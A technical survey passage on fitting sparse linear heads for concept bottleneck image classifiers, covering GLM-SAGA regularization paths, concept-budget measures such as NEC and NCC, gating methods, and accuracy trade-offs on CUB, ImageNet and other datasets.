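Storing residuals instead of gradients makes the method practical on ImageNet. With 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, the full gradient for one image has 4.5 million entries, while its residuals are 1,000 numbers. At four bytes each, the table for 1.3 million images takes about 5 GB. The saving works only if the gradient comes from the loss alone, so the squared penalty appears in step 4 rather than step 3. Wong and colleagues note that the existing proof of fast convergence no longer strictly covers this arrangement, but they found that the method converges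 well in practice.

#### The regularization path

GLM-SAGA fits a whole series of heads, called the regularization path. It starts from the smallest λ at which every weight is zero, λ_max. With all weights at zero, the biases alone make the predictions, and the best they can do is give each class its share of the training images, $\pi_c$. Let $m_{ck}$ be the average standardized score of concept k over the images of class c. At this point the loss falls by $\pi_c |m_{ck}|$ for each unit by which $w_{ck}$ moves in the better direction, so

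$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{\alpha} \max_{c,k}\; \pi_c\, |m_{ck}|$$

This is Wong and colleagues' formula with a yes/no class indicator as the target. Each ImageNet class has about a thousandth of the images, so a concept that averages five standard deviations above the mean within its class gets a nonzero weight only when λ falls to about 0.005. At the worked example's λ of 0.1, all weights in the ImageNet head would be zero.

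The solver lowers λ from λ_max to a thousandth of that value in 100 logarithmic steps, so each λ is about 7% smaller than the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution (a warm start), which takes fewer passes over the data than starting from zero because neighboring solutions are similar. The path usually begins with a few strong concepts and adds weaker ones as the penalty falls.

For each λ, the solver stops when the weights and biases change by less than 0.0001 in a step. ImageNet's batches vary too much for that test, so Wong and colleagues stop when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 for five passes over the data. The solver's documentation on the *glm saga* PyPI page describes the loss-based rule as more accurate but slower. The weights also have to start at zero.

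Wong and colleagues timed glmnet and GLM-SAGA on 100-step paths for CIFAR-10, using the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. On 1,000 images, glmnet took 2 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 9. On all 50,000, glmnet took 776 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 33. The comparison is uneven because glmnet ran on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA on a graphics card, but the ability to use a graphics card is one of GLM-SAGA's main advantages. *Enhanced Cyclic Coordinate Descent Methods for Elastic Net Penalized Linear Models* (2025) reports an average threefold speedup for coordinate descent, the method glmnet uses, but this would not have closed the gap on the full CIFAR-10 set. For a few thousand images, glmnet remains a sensible choice.

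glmnet also has controls that GLM-SAGA's documented interface lacks. *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* (Tay, Narasimhan and Hastie, 2021) describes a separate penalty factor for each variable and upper and lower limits on each coefficient. Someone building a medical classifier could exempt a required clinical sign from the penalty so that it always stays in the model, or forbid a negative weight where one would make no sense.

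### Choosing λ and α

The path gives the builder about 100 heads to choose from. One way to choose is by accuracy on validation images, which are not used in the fitting. Statisticians often take the λ with the lowest validation error, but in a CBM this tends to select a head with many concepts, because accuracy usually keeps rising slowly as the penalty weakens. Wong and colleagues instead take the sparsest head whose accuracy is within 5% of the best on the path. This directly trades accuracy for sparsity, but the number of concepts per class then differs between datasets.

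The other approach is to choose a target number of nonzero weights and accept the resulting accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues choose λ so that each model has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class on average, which they found kept decisions interpretable and accuracy good. Their ImageNet head has 34,550 nonzero weights, less than 0.8% of the total. That percentage is hard to interpret without the vocabulary size, since 30 concepts per class would be about 14% of the much smaller CUB vocabulary. De Santis and colleagues also tune λ to a target sparsity.

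Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use a path of 50 λ values that ends at λ_max/500. They take the head whose average number of nonzero weights is closest to the target, then remove the smallest weights until the average matches exactly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which organizes concepts in a hierarchy, leaves the elastic net out of its main experiments because other methods control the number of concepts more precisely.

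The number of nonzero weights also depends on which weights are treated as zero. Soft-thresholding sets weights exactly to zero, so the count needs no cutoff. An ordinary gradient optimizer with the L1 term added to its loss generally leaves small but nonzero weights, so the count does need one. In its additional elastic-net experiments, *Concept Flow Models* treats any weight with absolute value below 0.01 as zero. Hundreds of such weights can together change a class score, even though each has little effect.

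The number of nonzero weights is much more informative than λ for comparing heads. The same λ can impose a strong or weak penalty, depending on whether the loss is a sum or an average, how many classes there are, and how the builder scaled the scores.

Researchers agree less on how to choose α, but in practice they rarely vary it. The PyPI page gives 0.8 and 0.99 as typical values. Oikarinen and colleagues used 0.99 in 2023, and De Santis and colleagues used the same solver and α in 2026. With α = 0.99, the penalty is almost a pure lasso. For a weight of 1, the squared part contributes 1% of the penalty's slope, and in the worked example the weights differ from the lasso's by less than 0.001.

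The remaining 1% of the penalty, the squared term, is there mainly for correlated concepts, among which it tends to spread the weight. Tay and colleagues recommend an α close to but below 1 for sparse models when correlation is a concern, but Candia and Tsang (2019), in *eNetXplorer*, describe choosing α objectively as a practical challenge. The 0.99 used in CBMs looks more like an inherited default than a tuned value, so anyone who plans to interpret individual weights has good reason to refit the head at 0.8 or 0.9 and see which concepts change.

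### Problems in practice

With a very large vocabulary, the solver may not reach the sparsity that the builder wants, as Oikarinen and colleagues found on ImageNet without the duplicate filter. The builder can check whether the solver is the cause by computing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which takes one pass over the training images. At the exact solution, the slope for every zero weight is at most λα in absolute value, so if many zero weights exceed that limit, the solver stopped too early. The usual fixes are a stricter stopping rule and a different learning rate. glmnet uses a similar check, described by Tay and colleagues, to make sure that a shortcut for skipping variables has not left out any that belong in the model.

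Memory can run out before convergence becomes a problem, because the scores take more space as the number of concepts grows, even though the residual table does not. For 1.3 million images and the 9,087 concepts of the unfiltered ImageNet list, the scores alone take about 47 GB at four bytes each. Filtering out duplicate concepts before fitting reduces both the memory and convergence problems.

Classes also have different numbers of concepts, because a single λ applies to all of them and the target is an average. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the counts for heads with an average of five concepts per class on CUB and Places365. Most classes had about five nonzero weights, but a few had more. A claim that a model "uses five concepts per class" may therefore be false for the class a reader cares about.

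Some of this inequality is reasonable, since some classes are more varied or harder to tell apart than others, but some of it comes from class size. By the formula for λ_max, a concept that averages 0.5 in a class with half the training images has a starting slope of 0.25. A concept that averages 3 in a class with 1% of the images has a slope of only 0.03, although it is far more distinctive. The rare class therefore gets its first concepts much later on the path. De Santis and colleagues see a similar pattern in their skin-lesion data, where "melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole) has a richer set of concepts than "dermatofibroma", and they suggest class imbalance as a possible reason. A rare disease may thus have a short list because it had few training images, not because it is simple to recognize.

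GLM-SAGA accepts a weight for each image, so a builder can make all classes count equally. The biases then no longer reflect how common each class is, which matters if the classifier will be used on the same mix of classes as in the training data.

Biases are worth checking even without such reweighting. It is reasonable to leave them out of the penalty, because penalizing them would pull the predicted class frequencies away from the real ones, but they can then be large while every weight is small. At the start of the path, the bias of a class with half the images exceeds that of a class with 1% by the logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. With weights of at most 1, it takes several strong concept scores to overcome such a gap, and a chart that shows only concepts omits it. An explanation of why the model preferred one class to another should therefore include the difference between their biases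 as well as the concept contributions.

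## Setting a fixed budget of concepts

Anyone setting a concept budget first has to decide what to count. "This model uses five concepts" can mean that each class has five nonzero weights on average, that five concepts account for each prediction, or that the whole model has a vocabulary of five concepts.

These numbers can be very different. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers for the 200 bird species of CUB. A sparse layer fitted with GLM-SAGA uses five features per class and 809 different features in total. The paper's own models also use five per class, but draw them from a shared set of only 50. Checking what every feature responds to therefore takes about 16 times as much work with the GLM-SAGA layer.

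### Counting concepts

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) so that researchers could compare models at equal sparsity. With C classes and K concepts,

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[w_{ck} \neq 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. NEC depends only on the weights, so computing it takes no images.

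De Santis and colleagues count contributions instead. Let $u_{ck}(x) = |w_{ck}\, s_k(x)|$ be the absolute contribution of concept $k$ to class $c$ on image $x$, and let $u_{c(1)}(x)$ be the largest of these for the class, $u_{c(2)}(x)$ the next largest, and so on. For a coverage level τ, the number of contributing concepts is

$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \min\Big\{m : \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{c(j)}(x_i) \ge \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{ck}(x_i)\Big\}$$

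With τ = 0.95, as in the experiments, NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. The average is over all classes, although one can also count only the predicted class.

The table extends the earlier example of an orange to three classes and five concepts. Contributions are absolute values.

| Concept | Score | Orange: weight | Orange: contribution | Lemon: weight | Lemon: contribution | Tennis ball: weight | Tennis ball: contribution |
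|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| citrus fruit | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| an orange color | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a yellow color | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a pitted rind | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| a fuzzy surface | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Total contribution | | | 2.5 | | 1.65 | | 0.65 |
| Count | | 3 nonzero | 2 for 95% | 4 nonzero | 3 for 95% | 2 nonzero | 2 for 95% |

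The nine nonzero weights give an NEC of 9/3 = 3. For "orange", 95% of the total is 2.375, and the two largest contributions add up to 2.4, so two concepts are enough. On this one image, NCC is (2 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.3. The whole model has a vocabulary of five concepts.

NCC cannot exceed NEC, because a concept with zero weight contributes nothing. A limit of five on NCC is therefore looser than the same limit on NEC. NCC also depends on the images, so the same head can have a different NCC on another dataset. Neither number includes the biases.

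De Santis and colleagues proposed NCC because an NEC limit also restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 15 nonzero weights and so at most 15 concepts. A two-class model with a single output can use only five. That may be too few for a class that varies a lot, such as ImageNet's pineapples, which include both peeled fruit and plants in a field. NCC lets such a class have weights on many concepts as long as only a few of them matter for any one image.

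The objection matters for the seven classes of ISIC2018, where an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts, but hardly matters for ImageNet, where it allows 5,000 nonzero weights. Limiting NCC also has a drawback for the reader, because the full list of concepts for a class may be long even though the explanation of each prediction is short. Low counts on either measure also limit leakage, though De Santis and colleagues find that they do not eliminate it.

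### A budget for each class

The usual target is five concepts per class. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock et al.) justifies this with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 finding that people can consider about seven things at once, give or take two, which puts five at the low end of the range.

Srivastava and colleagues prune the nearest head on the regularization path to hit the target exactly. This does little damage because that head is already close to the target. Pruning a head fitted for a much larger budget is riskier. On CUB, they kept only the five largest weights per class and counted how many predictions changed. In their own model, already fitted to an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed, compared with 49% in a label-free bottleneck and 81% in the model of Yang and colleagues. A chart of the five largest weights is therefore a poor explanation of the predictions of a head that has many more.

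Refitting at a lower budget also changes the weights that remain. For one bird photograph, Srivastava and colleagues list the contributions in a label-free bottleneck before and after refitting it to an NEC of 5:

| Concept | Usual sparsity | NEC = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a brown and white color scheme | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| NOT white and black coloration | 1.66 | not in the top five |
| iridescent feathers | 1.37 | 0.27 |
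| NOT a black bib with white stripes | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| NOT a black and white color scheme | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| NOT yellowish-brown wings | not in the top five | 0.25 |
| all other concepts | 4.22 | 0.00 |

"Iridescent feathers" lost four-fifths of its contribution, although the photograph and the concept scores stayed the same. Anyone who reports that a concept matters a lot for a class should therefore also state the budget.

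#### Few features, shared between classes

Norrenbrock and colleagues built three models that limit both the number of features per class and the total number of features. These models use the network's own unnamed features instead of concept scores, but the methods for choosing their sparse heads are also relevant to CBMs.

The SLDD-Model, from *Take 5*, first selects 50 of the network's 2,048 features. A modified GLM-SAGA treats each feature's weights for all classes as one block and sets the block to zero unless its length (the root of the sum of squares) exceeds a threshold. The procedure lowers the penalty until one new feature enters, keeps that feature, and restarts, repeating this until it has 50. GLM-SAGA then fits an ordinary path on those 50. Norrenbrock and colleagues take a head from this path with an average of at most five weights per class, then retrain the network beneath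 the frozen head. An extra term in the training loss rewards features that respond to different parts of the image, because duplicates would use up some of a class's few weights.

The limit of 50 features forces classes to share them. Two hundred species with five features each need 1,000 weights, so each feature is used by 20 species on average. In the GLM-SAGA layer with 809 features, the average is just over one. A feature used by only one class can become a detector for that class, and then it explains the class no better than the concept "cars" explains "automobile". In PIP-Net, an earlier model that limits only the number of features per class, some features had 99% of their activation on one class.

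*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) also simplifies the weights. It starts from the least penalized head on the path, keeps only the largest weights (five per class on average), and replaces each with +α or −α, where α is the average size of the kept weights. It then trains the network with this head frozen, computes a new head for the changed features, and repeats the cycle several times. Unlike Srivastava and colleagues, who prune as little as possible, Q-SENN prunes heavily and relies on further training to compensate.

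Equal weights are meant to make the features behave more like yes/no concepts. If a feature had a weight of 0.9 for one species and 0.3 for another, the network could favor the first species just by increasing the feature's value. With equal weights, increasing it adds the same amount to both species' scores, so other features have to distinguish them.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested the models on a version of CUB in which the background indicates the species in the training images but not in the test images. Accuracy was 39% for the dense network, 36% for a GLM-SAGA layer with five features per class, 64% for the SLDD-Model and 67% for Q-SENN. Sparsity alone evidently did not stop the network from relying on backgrounds. Most of the gain came from selecting a few shared features and retraining the network to use them.

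#### QPM's quadratic program

QPM chooses the features and the weights together. Let $v_k$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{ck}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it and 0 otherwise. The program is

$$\max_{v,\,w}\; \sum_{c,k} a_{ck}\, w_{ck}\, v_k \;-\; \sum_{k,l} r_{kl}\, v_k v_l \;+\; \sum_k q_k v_k$$

subject to

$$\sum_k v_k = 50, \qquad \sum_k w_{ck}\, v_k = 5 \;\text{ for every class}, \qquad \sum_k w_{ck}\, w_{c'k}\, v_k < 5 \;\text{ for every pair of classes}$$

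The coefficient $a_{ck}$ is the correlation between feature $k$ and the yes/no label for class $c$, so the first sum rewards assigning features to the classes they correlate positively with. The redundancy $r_{kl}$ is large when two features correlate with the same classes, and $q_k$ is a bonus for features that respond to a small part of the image. The last constraint prevents any two classes from having the same five features.

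CUB has 19,900 pairs of classes, so the solver starts with only a limit on the total number of assignments and adds other constraints only when a solution violates them. This usually takes less than four hours for a dataset like CUB and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The result is within 1% of the best possible value. The network then trains further with the assignments fixed, as in the other two models.

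| | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weights | any number | −α, 0, α | 0, 1 |
| Features per class | five on average | five on average | exactly five |
| Bias for each class | yes | yes | no |
| Source of the weights | regularization path | largest weights on the path | quadratic program |

All three give the reader one table of weights that applies to every image, and QPM's is the simplest. Each class is a set of five features, and its score is their sum. QPM's Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one for the head, so it makes sense that the model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that did not show the head. Even with equal weights, a feature that varies more between images affects the score more.

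Retraining could leave the concept names no longer matching what the concepts measure. A CBM builder could avoid this by running the quadratic program on fixed concept scores, but then nothing would compensate for the crude weights. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the procedure to a visual foundation model and also retrains after the program has chosen the assignments.

### A budget for the whole model

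Using fewer concepts can also make a classifier simpler. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) describes LM4CV, a method that fixes the number of concepts, K, for the entire task. It first trains K vectors in CLIP's embedding space together with a classification head. It then replaces each vector with a closely matching phrase from a large pool written by a language model. A dense head takes the scores for these K phrases as input.

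A dense head gives every class a weight on every concept, so its NEC equals K. To compare LM4CV with other models at an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues had to cut its vocabulary to five phrases for all 200 bird species. The same five phrases appear in every explanation, so "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species" is listed even for birds that are not pelicans. For one photograph, the contributions ranged from +383 for a reddish-brown head to −244 for mottled brown plumage, so large terms mostly cancel. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in an LM4CV model with a larger vocabulary, 98% of its predictions changed.

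This comparison puts LM4CV at a disadvantage because NEC does not account for vocabulary size. A dense head over 50 concepts has an NEC of 50, while the label-free ImageNet head has an NEC of about 35 with a vocabulary of about 4,500 concepts. The dense head is worse for explaining a single class, but a person could check what each of its 50 concepts responds to.

#### Growing the vocabulary until it suffices

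K is hard to choose in advance because some tasks need more concepts than others. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, let the vocabulary grow until it can stand in for a black-box classifier, the teacher. For images, the teacher is a small neural network on top of the backbone's features. The candidate concepts are the units of a sparse autoencoder. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the selected concepts by least squares. The residual R is the part they leave unexplained.
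2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current head. The units that respond most strongly there, on enough images, become the candidates.
3. Give each candidate the score $\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert / \lVert c_j \rVert$, where $c_j$ lists unit $j$'s activations over all images, and add the candidate with the highest score.
4. Retrain the head on the enlarged set.

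The division in step 3 stops a unit from being picked just because its activations are large. Suppose the residuals on four images are 0.9, 0.8, −0.1 and 0. A unit with activations 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 1.7/√2, or about 1.2. A unit with activations 3, 0, 0, 0 has a larger product with the residual, 2.7, but scores 2.7/3 = 0.9. The procedure therefore picks the first unit, which helps on two images.

In a run on ten easy ImageNet classes, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. The search ends when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when neither accuracy nor the explained share of the teacher's outputs has improved for several rounds, when no good candidate is left, or after a set number of rounds.

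The final vocabulary averaged 145 concepts over six image datasets, compared with 231 when Stammer and colleagues added units at random. For three of the datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's own full accuracy, while the skin lesion dataset required 135. With so few concepts, a builder has time to name each one carefully, for instance by editing images to see what changes its score.

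"Enough" here means enough to imitate the teacher. Stammer and colleagues point out that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the selected concepts will reproduce it. The user still gets one weight table for all images, but a single class can use any number of the selected concepts.

The model can also stop early on easy images. In the last stage of training, each step picks a random number of concepts to keep, starting from the first selected, and sets the rest to zero. This teaches the head to work with any number of leading concepts. At test time, the model adds concepts in the same order until its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on an image of a gorilla and three on a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear. The weights are the same however many concepts are used, so the table remains valid, but the user has to know where the model stopped.

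### A budget for each input

Limiting each class to a few concepts barely reduces the number used across all classes. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that a label-free bottleneck for ImageNet used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts per image. A concept has no effect on the class scores only if its own score is zero or its weights for all 1,000 classes are zero, and both are rare. The softmax uses all 1,000 class scores to compute each probability, so every remaining concept can affect the probabilities.

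This matters less when explaining why the model preferred one class to another, because a reader needs only the concepts with a nonzero weight for either class, or about 70 at 35 per class. But sparse weights alone don't give a short list of everything that affected the prediction.

One remedy is a gate that switches concepts on or off separately for each image. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, compute the class score as

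$$z_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, g_k(x)\, s_k(x), \qquad g_k(x) \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_k(x))$$

where $s_k(x)$ is the CLIP similarity and the gate $g_k(x)$ is 1 with probability $p_k(x)$ and 0 otherwise. A second linear layer, followed by a sigmoid, computes $p_k(x)$ from CLIP's image vector. Training adds a penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) for departing from a prior in which each gate is almost always off. Because a yes/no gate has no useful gradient, training uses a smooth approximation to it.

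The prior favors a certain level of sparsity but doesn't fix the number of active concepts. Panousis and colleagues set it to 0.0001, which would leave less than one of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts active on an average image. But they give the penalty a very small weight, and about 8.5% of the concepts stay active with their ResNet-50 model.

Schrodi and colleagues tie each gate to the concept's own score:

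$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} \max(0,\; s_k(x) - o_k)$$

The offset $o_k$ is learned during training and cannot be negative. An elastic-net penalty on the gated values pushes most of them to zero, and a second elastic-net penalty keeps the weights sparse. Because the sparse head tended to rely too much on a single concept, a random 20% of the gated concepts are also switched off during training.

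The table gives the average number of concepts used per image. The models have different vocabularies and backbones, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Dataset | Label-free bottleneck, no gate | Panousis and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Schrodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 212 of 212 | 45 of 211 | 81 of 200 |
| Places365 | 1,820 of 2,008 | 182 of 2,202 | 51 of 1,825 |
| ImageNet | 4,238 of 4,521 | 384 of 4,505 | 21 of 3,000 |

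Percentages can make these lists look shorter than they are. The 8.5% that Panousis and colleagues report amounts to 384 concepts, far more than anyone would read for one photograph.

The two gates also differ in what a user can read from the model as a whole. With the gate of Schrodi and colleagues, a global table still describes the model if it lists an offset beside each concept. A concept with a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 1 adds nothing to the class score until its own score passes 1, and at a score of 3 it adds 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. They write a concept's contribution as the weight times the score before subtracting the offset, which would give 1.5. These contributions do not add up to the class score, so the gated value is safer to use. The concepts in their model also have no names, so people have to label them from example images.

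In the model of Panousis and colleagues, the weight table does not show when a weight applies. Each concept's gate depends on hundreds of unnamed numbers in the image vector, and a concept can be switched off even when its score is high. The reliable way to read the weights is therefore one image at a time, together with the list of active gates. Averaging the gate probabilities over a class's images, as they suggest, shows which concepts are usually on for that class, but not why. If the model samples its gates at test time, an image's list of active gates can change from one run to the next.

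In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) compute the weights from the concept phrases and not from the image, so the concept selection they call dynamic is not a per-image gate. A hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another, turns each phrase's CLIP vector into one raw weight per class. A function called sparsemax then subtracts the same amount from all of a class's raw weights and sets any negative results to zero. It chooses the amount so that the remaining weights add up to τ, here a temperature that the model learns.

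Suppose the raw weights for "lemon" are 1.0 for yellow color, 0.7 for citrus fruit and 0.2 for oval shape. With τ = 0.5, sparsemax subtracts 0.6 and leaves 0.4, 0.1 and 0. With τ = 0.2, it leaves only yellow color, with a weight of 0.2. A higher τ therefore keeps more concepts, although Du and colleagues write that it keeps fewer.

The user gets one weight table for all images, with an average NEC of about 29 in the ResNet-50 experiments. A builder can replace the concept list and get new weights from the hypernetwork without fitting a new head. But the weights for a class share a fixed total, so each one depends on which other concepts are in the list. If the builder deletes yellow color from the lemon example at τ = 0.5, the weight of citrus fruit rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even though nothing about citrus fruit or the images has changed.

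## How much accuracy is lost as the head gets sparser

Cutting a head from all its concepts to about 30 per class usually lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. Going from 30 to five can lower it by anywhere from almost zero to more than 20 points, depending on the concepts and the backbone.

### From a dense head to about 30 concepts per class

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted a dense head and a sparse head on each of their five datasets. The sparse heads had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

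| Dataset | Backbone | Concepts | Dense head | Sparse head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 128 | 87.50% | 86.40% | −1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 824 | 67.93% | 65.13% | −2.80 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 211 | 74.25% | 74.31% | +0.06 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 2,202 | 48.25% | 43.68% | −4.57 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 4,505 | 74.09% | 71.95% | −2.14 |

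The difference on CUB is smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.29 points), so the two heads are equally accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The dense CUB head has 42,200 weights but only about 5,900 training images, so it can fit accidental patterns that don't hold in new images. The penalty limits this overfitting, which makes up for the information it discards. Sparsity also discards a smaller share of the concepts on CUB, because 30 concepts are a much larger part of its small vocabulary.

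Sparsity explains only part of the accuracy gap to the original network, and its share varies by dataset. On ImageNet, the unmodified ResNet-50 reaches 76.13%. Replacing its features with concept scores lowers accuracy by 2.0 points, and making the head sparse lowers it by another 2.1. On CUB, the whole loss of 2.4 points comes from the concept scores. On Places365, almost all of the loss comes from sparsity, because the dense bottleneck is only 0.3 points below the original network. Comparing only the original network with the finished CBM therefore doesn't show whether to improve the concepts or relax the sparsity penalty.

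### From 30 concepts to five

Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy at six levels of NEC (the average number of nonzero weights per class): 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They reported accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over all six levels for the label-free pipeline and for their own model, VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from an object detector.

| Dataset | Backbone | Label-free, NEC = 5 | Label-free, average | VLG-CBM, NEC = 5 | VLG-CBM, average |
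|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 84.05% | 85.43% | 88.55% | 88.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 56.52% | 62.24% | 65.73% | 66.48% |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 31.35% | 52.70% | 60.38% | 66.03% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 53.51% | 69.11% | 75.79% | 75.82% |
| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 52.88% | 62.24% | 59.74% | 62.70% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 60.30% | 67.92% | 73.15% | 73.98% |

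The average understates the drop because it includes the accuracy at 5 concepts per class. For the label-free CUB model with the ResNet-18, accuracy averages 72.2% over the other five levels, almost 19 points higher than at 5. The finding that CUB loses no accuracy therefore holds at about 30 concepts per class but not at 5.

The same figures show roughly where accuracy drops. If accuracy never exceeds the 74.3% that Oikarinen and colleagues measured at about 30 concepts, it must be at least 64% at 10 concepts for the other five levels to average 72.2%. At least half of the 21-point fall from 30 concepts to 5 would therefore occur between 10 and 5.

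VLG-CBM's accuracy changes little in most rows as the head gets sparser, but this doesn't by itself show that five concepts are enough. The model searches each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class, so information about the class leaks into the scores.

De Santis and colleagues therefore compared their model, the Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), with a version of VLG-CBM that looks for every concept in every image. They also compared it with DN-CBM, which uses general-purpose concepts that a sparse autoencoder extracted from CLIP. They controlled NCC, the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the contributions to a class score. The averages below again cover NCC levels from 5 to 30.

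| Model | CUB, NCC = 5 | CUB, average | ISIC2018, NCC = 5 | ISIC2018, average | ImageNet, NCC = 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.75% | 75.51% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM, every image | 69.12% | 72.25% | 64.55% | 72.61% | – | – |
| Label-free | 58.08% | 71.09% | 61.44% | 67.55% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 66.19% | 43.92% | 56.08% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
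| Original network | 76.67% | | 79.37% | | 76.15% | |

All the models except DN-CBM use a ResNet-18 for CUB and a ResNet-50 for ISIC2018 and ImageNet, each trained on the dataset it is used for. M-CBM has 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet, while the label-free model has 208, 35 and 4,523. The corrected VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because running the detector for every concept on every image would have taken about 300 GPU-days.

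At an NCC of 5, M-CBM's accuracy is 3.0 points below the original network's on CUB, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on ISIC2018. Because the ISIC2018 classes are very unequal in size, balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, is also useful there. It is 75.4% for the original network and 70.1% for M-CBM.

### Why results at different NEC or NCC are not comparable

A model's accuracy depends on how many concepts it uses, so a difference in accuracy between one model at five concepts and another at 30 reflects both the quality of the models and the number of concepts. On CUB, the label-free model scores 58.1% at an NCC of 5 and M-CBM scores 73.7%, a gap of almost 16 points, but the gap averaged over the six NCC levels is only 3 points.

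The two measures also differ at the same number. De Santis and colleagues evaluated M-CBM under both limits:

| Dataset | NEC = 5 | NCC = 5 | Concepts in use, NEC = 5 | Concepts in use, NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72.54% | 73.70% | 253 | 271 |
| ISIC2018 | 69.38% | 72.75% | 29 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 71.23% | 72.18% | 2,343 | 2,572 |

Accuracy is about a point higher under the looser NCC limit than under the NEC limit on CUB and ImageNet, and 3.4 points higher on ISIC2018, where having few classes makes the NEC limit especially tight.

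Raw accuracies are not comparable if the original networks differ, even when the budgets are equal. The dense CUB classifier of Norrenbrock and colleagues reaches 86.6%, ten points more than the dense classifier De Santis and colleagues started from. It is fairer to compare how much accuracy each model loses relative to its own dense classifier.

### What makes the curve steep or flat

#### The classes

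CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photographs, and Srivastava and colleagues used the same CLIP backbone for both. At an NEC of 5, the label-free model's accuracy is 1.7 points lower than its average at the higher levels with 10 classes, and 6.9 points lower with 100. With more classes, each class has more similar classes that five concepts have to distinguish it from.

The similarity between classes also affects how much accuracy is lost. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested their sparse heads, which used about five ResNet-50 features per class, on four datasets of closely related classes, before and after retraining the underlying network.

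| Dataset | Classes | Dense | Five features per class | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 100 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Car models | 196 | 93.2% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 86.6% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Birds (NABirds) | 555 | 84.2% | 79.5% | 83.3% |

CUB loses twice as much accuracy as cars before retraining, although the two datasets have almost the same number of classes. Restricting the whole model to 50 shared features lowers the retrained accuracy by a further 1.3 points for aircraft, 1.5 for cars, 1.9 for CUB and 2.6 for NABirds.

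#### How specific the concepts are

An experiment by De Santis and colleagues gives the clearest evidence about concept quality. They kept M-CBM's backbone and sparse autoencoder but replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model to name and annotate the concepts, and they changed the text encoder that merges similar names. The new names were more generic and more alike, so more of them merged, and the ImageNet vocabulary shrank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. The concept layer also matched the new annotations less well, with the average area under the ROC curve falling from 0.89 to 0.71.

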